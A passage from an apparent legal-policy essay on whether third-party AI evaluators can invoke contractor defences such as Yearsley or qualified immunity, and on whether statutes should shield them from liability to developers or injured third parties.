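Detainees at a private immigration detention centre in Colorado sued its operator, the GEO Group, over having to clean the centre without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and over other work that paid $1 a day. GEO argued that the *Yearsley* rule made it immune from suit. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. A contractor that loses the argument before trial must therefore normally wait for a final judgment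 to appeal. Justice Kagan added that the government's own immunity does not pass to its contractors.

The evaluator could use *Yearsley* as a defense against the injured woman's claim if CAISI specified every test and the evaluator ran them exactly as told, but not if it designed the tests itself, as the trial judge found GEO had done with its work rules. Two months later the Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan had sued the military contractor that employed the bomber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), six justices let the claim proceed because Fluor had allegedly failed to follow the military's instructions. Three dissenters feared that such lawsuits would interfere with how the government conducts war.

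A different protection, qualified immunity, covers individuals sued for violating the Constitution. It defeats the claim unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was illegal. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that guards at a private prison in Tennessee could not claim it. The Court noted that the company ran the whole prison with little supervision, and that competition and insurance already encouraged it to do the job properly without being too timid.

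In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court unanimously granted qualified immunity to a private lawyer whom a California city had hired to help investigate a firefighter. The Court thought it unfair to leave him alone to face the lawsuit when the public employees he worked closely with were immune, and it worried that skilled outsiders would refuse public work. A specialist who joins a state agency's investigation for a month would resemble the lawyer, while a company that runs the agency's entire testing programme would resemble the prison operator. But qualified immunity would not stop the injured woman's negligence claim, which does not depend on the Constitution.

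| Evaluator | Constitutional duties | Protection if its test was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by a developer | None | None beyond ordinary defences |
| Designs its own tests under a federal contract | Usually none | Usually none |
| Follows an agency's exact instructions | Only where its work counts as the government's, as in a search | A defence under *Yearsley* |
| Individual expert working beside state officials | Yes, in that work | Qualified immunity from constitutional claims only |
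| Private regulator under an agency such as the SEC | Usually none | Absolute immunity for regulatory work |
| Government institute | Yes | Broad, with exceptions |

In general, an evaluator with a more public role has a stronger claim to immunity but also heavier constitutional duties. If an evaluator defended a negligence suit by claiming that it had acted for the government, it would give users grounds to argue that it had searched their conversations illegally. FINRA largely avoids this trade-off, but only by accepting close control by the SEC.

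### Should a statute protect evaluators?

Congress or a state could pass a law protecting evaluators from liability, whatever their constitutional status. Supporters can point out that METR's yearly revenue would cover little of a billion-dollar disaster, and that insurers may not offer enough cover. Fear of liability could also drive careful evaluators out of the field or make them write reports too vague to be useful. Some states followed similar reasoning when they passed laws protecting insurers, after Illinois's Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that an insurer could be liable to workers for careless safety inspections. The laws were meant partly to keep insurers inspecting workplaces.

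One argument against shielding evaluators from liability is that negligence law already protects those that take reasonable care. Liability also gives an evaluator a financial reason to resist a developer that hires it and wants quick approval. If evaluators were immune, victims would have to rely on the developer for compensation, and the developer might be insolvent or might persuade a jury that it had acted reasonably by trusting a qualified evaluator.

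The FRONTIER Act's proposed immunity is especially hard to justify. It covers only catastrophes, so the woman could apparently still sue a licensed evaluator for negligence if the waterworks attack hurt only her. But if the attack seriously hurt 60 people, enough to count as a catastrophe, none of them could sue the evaluator without proving wilful misconduct. California's abandoned certification shield had a different flaw, which was that it protected developers. The evidence rule that replaced it lets the jury decide the question of reasonable care.

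A better law would protect evaluators from claims by developers but not from claims by injured third parties. Developers are the most likely to sue over a critical report, so protecting evaluators from those claims would make honest criticism safer. In 1986, Congress gave similar protection to doctors who review other doctors' work, shielding them from damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts and gave the doctor under review a fair hearing. Protection from claims by injured third parties would mainly help evaluators that had approved unsafe models.

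Legislators could limit the risk of ruinous claims by capping damages instead of abolishing them. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, approved sellers of anti-terrorism technology must carry a set amount of insurance, and their liability for an attack cannot exceed it. An AI version would leave some victims of a large disaster without full compensation unless developers or the government paid the rest. But the insurer would still have a reason to care whether the tests were any good, and its premiums would give the evaluator a reason to care too.
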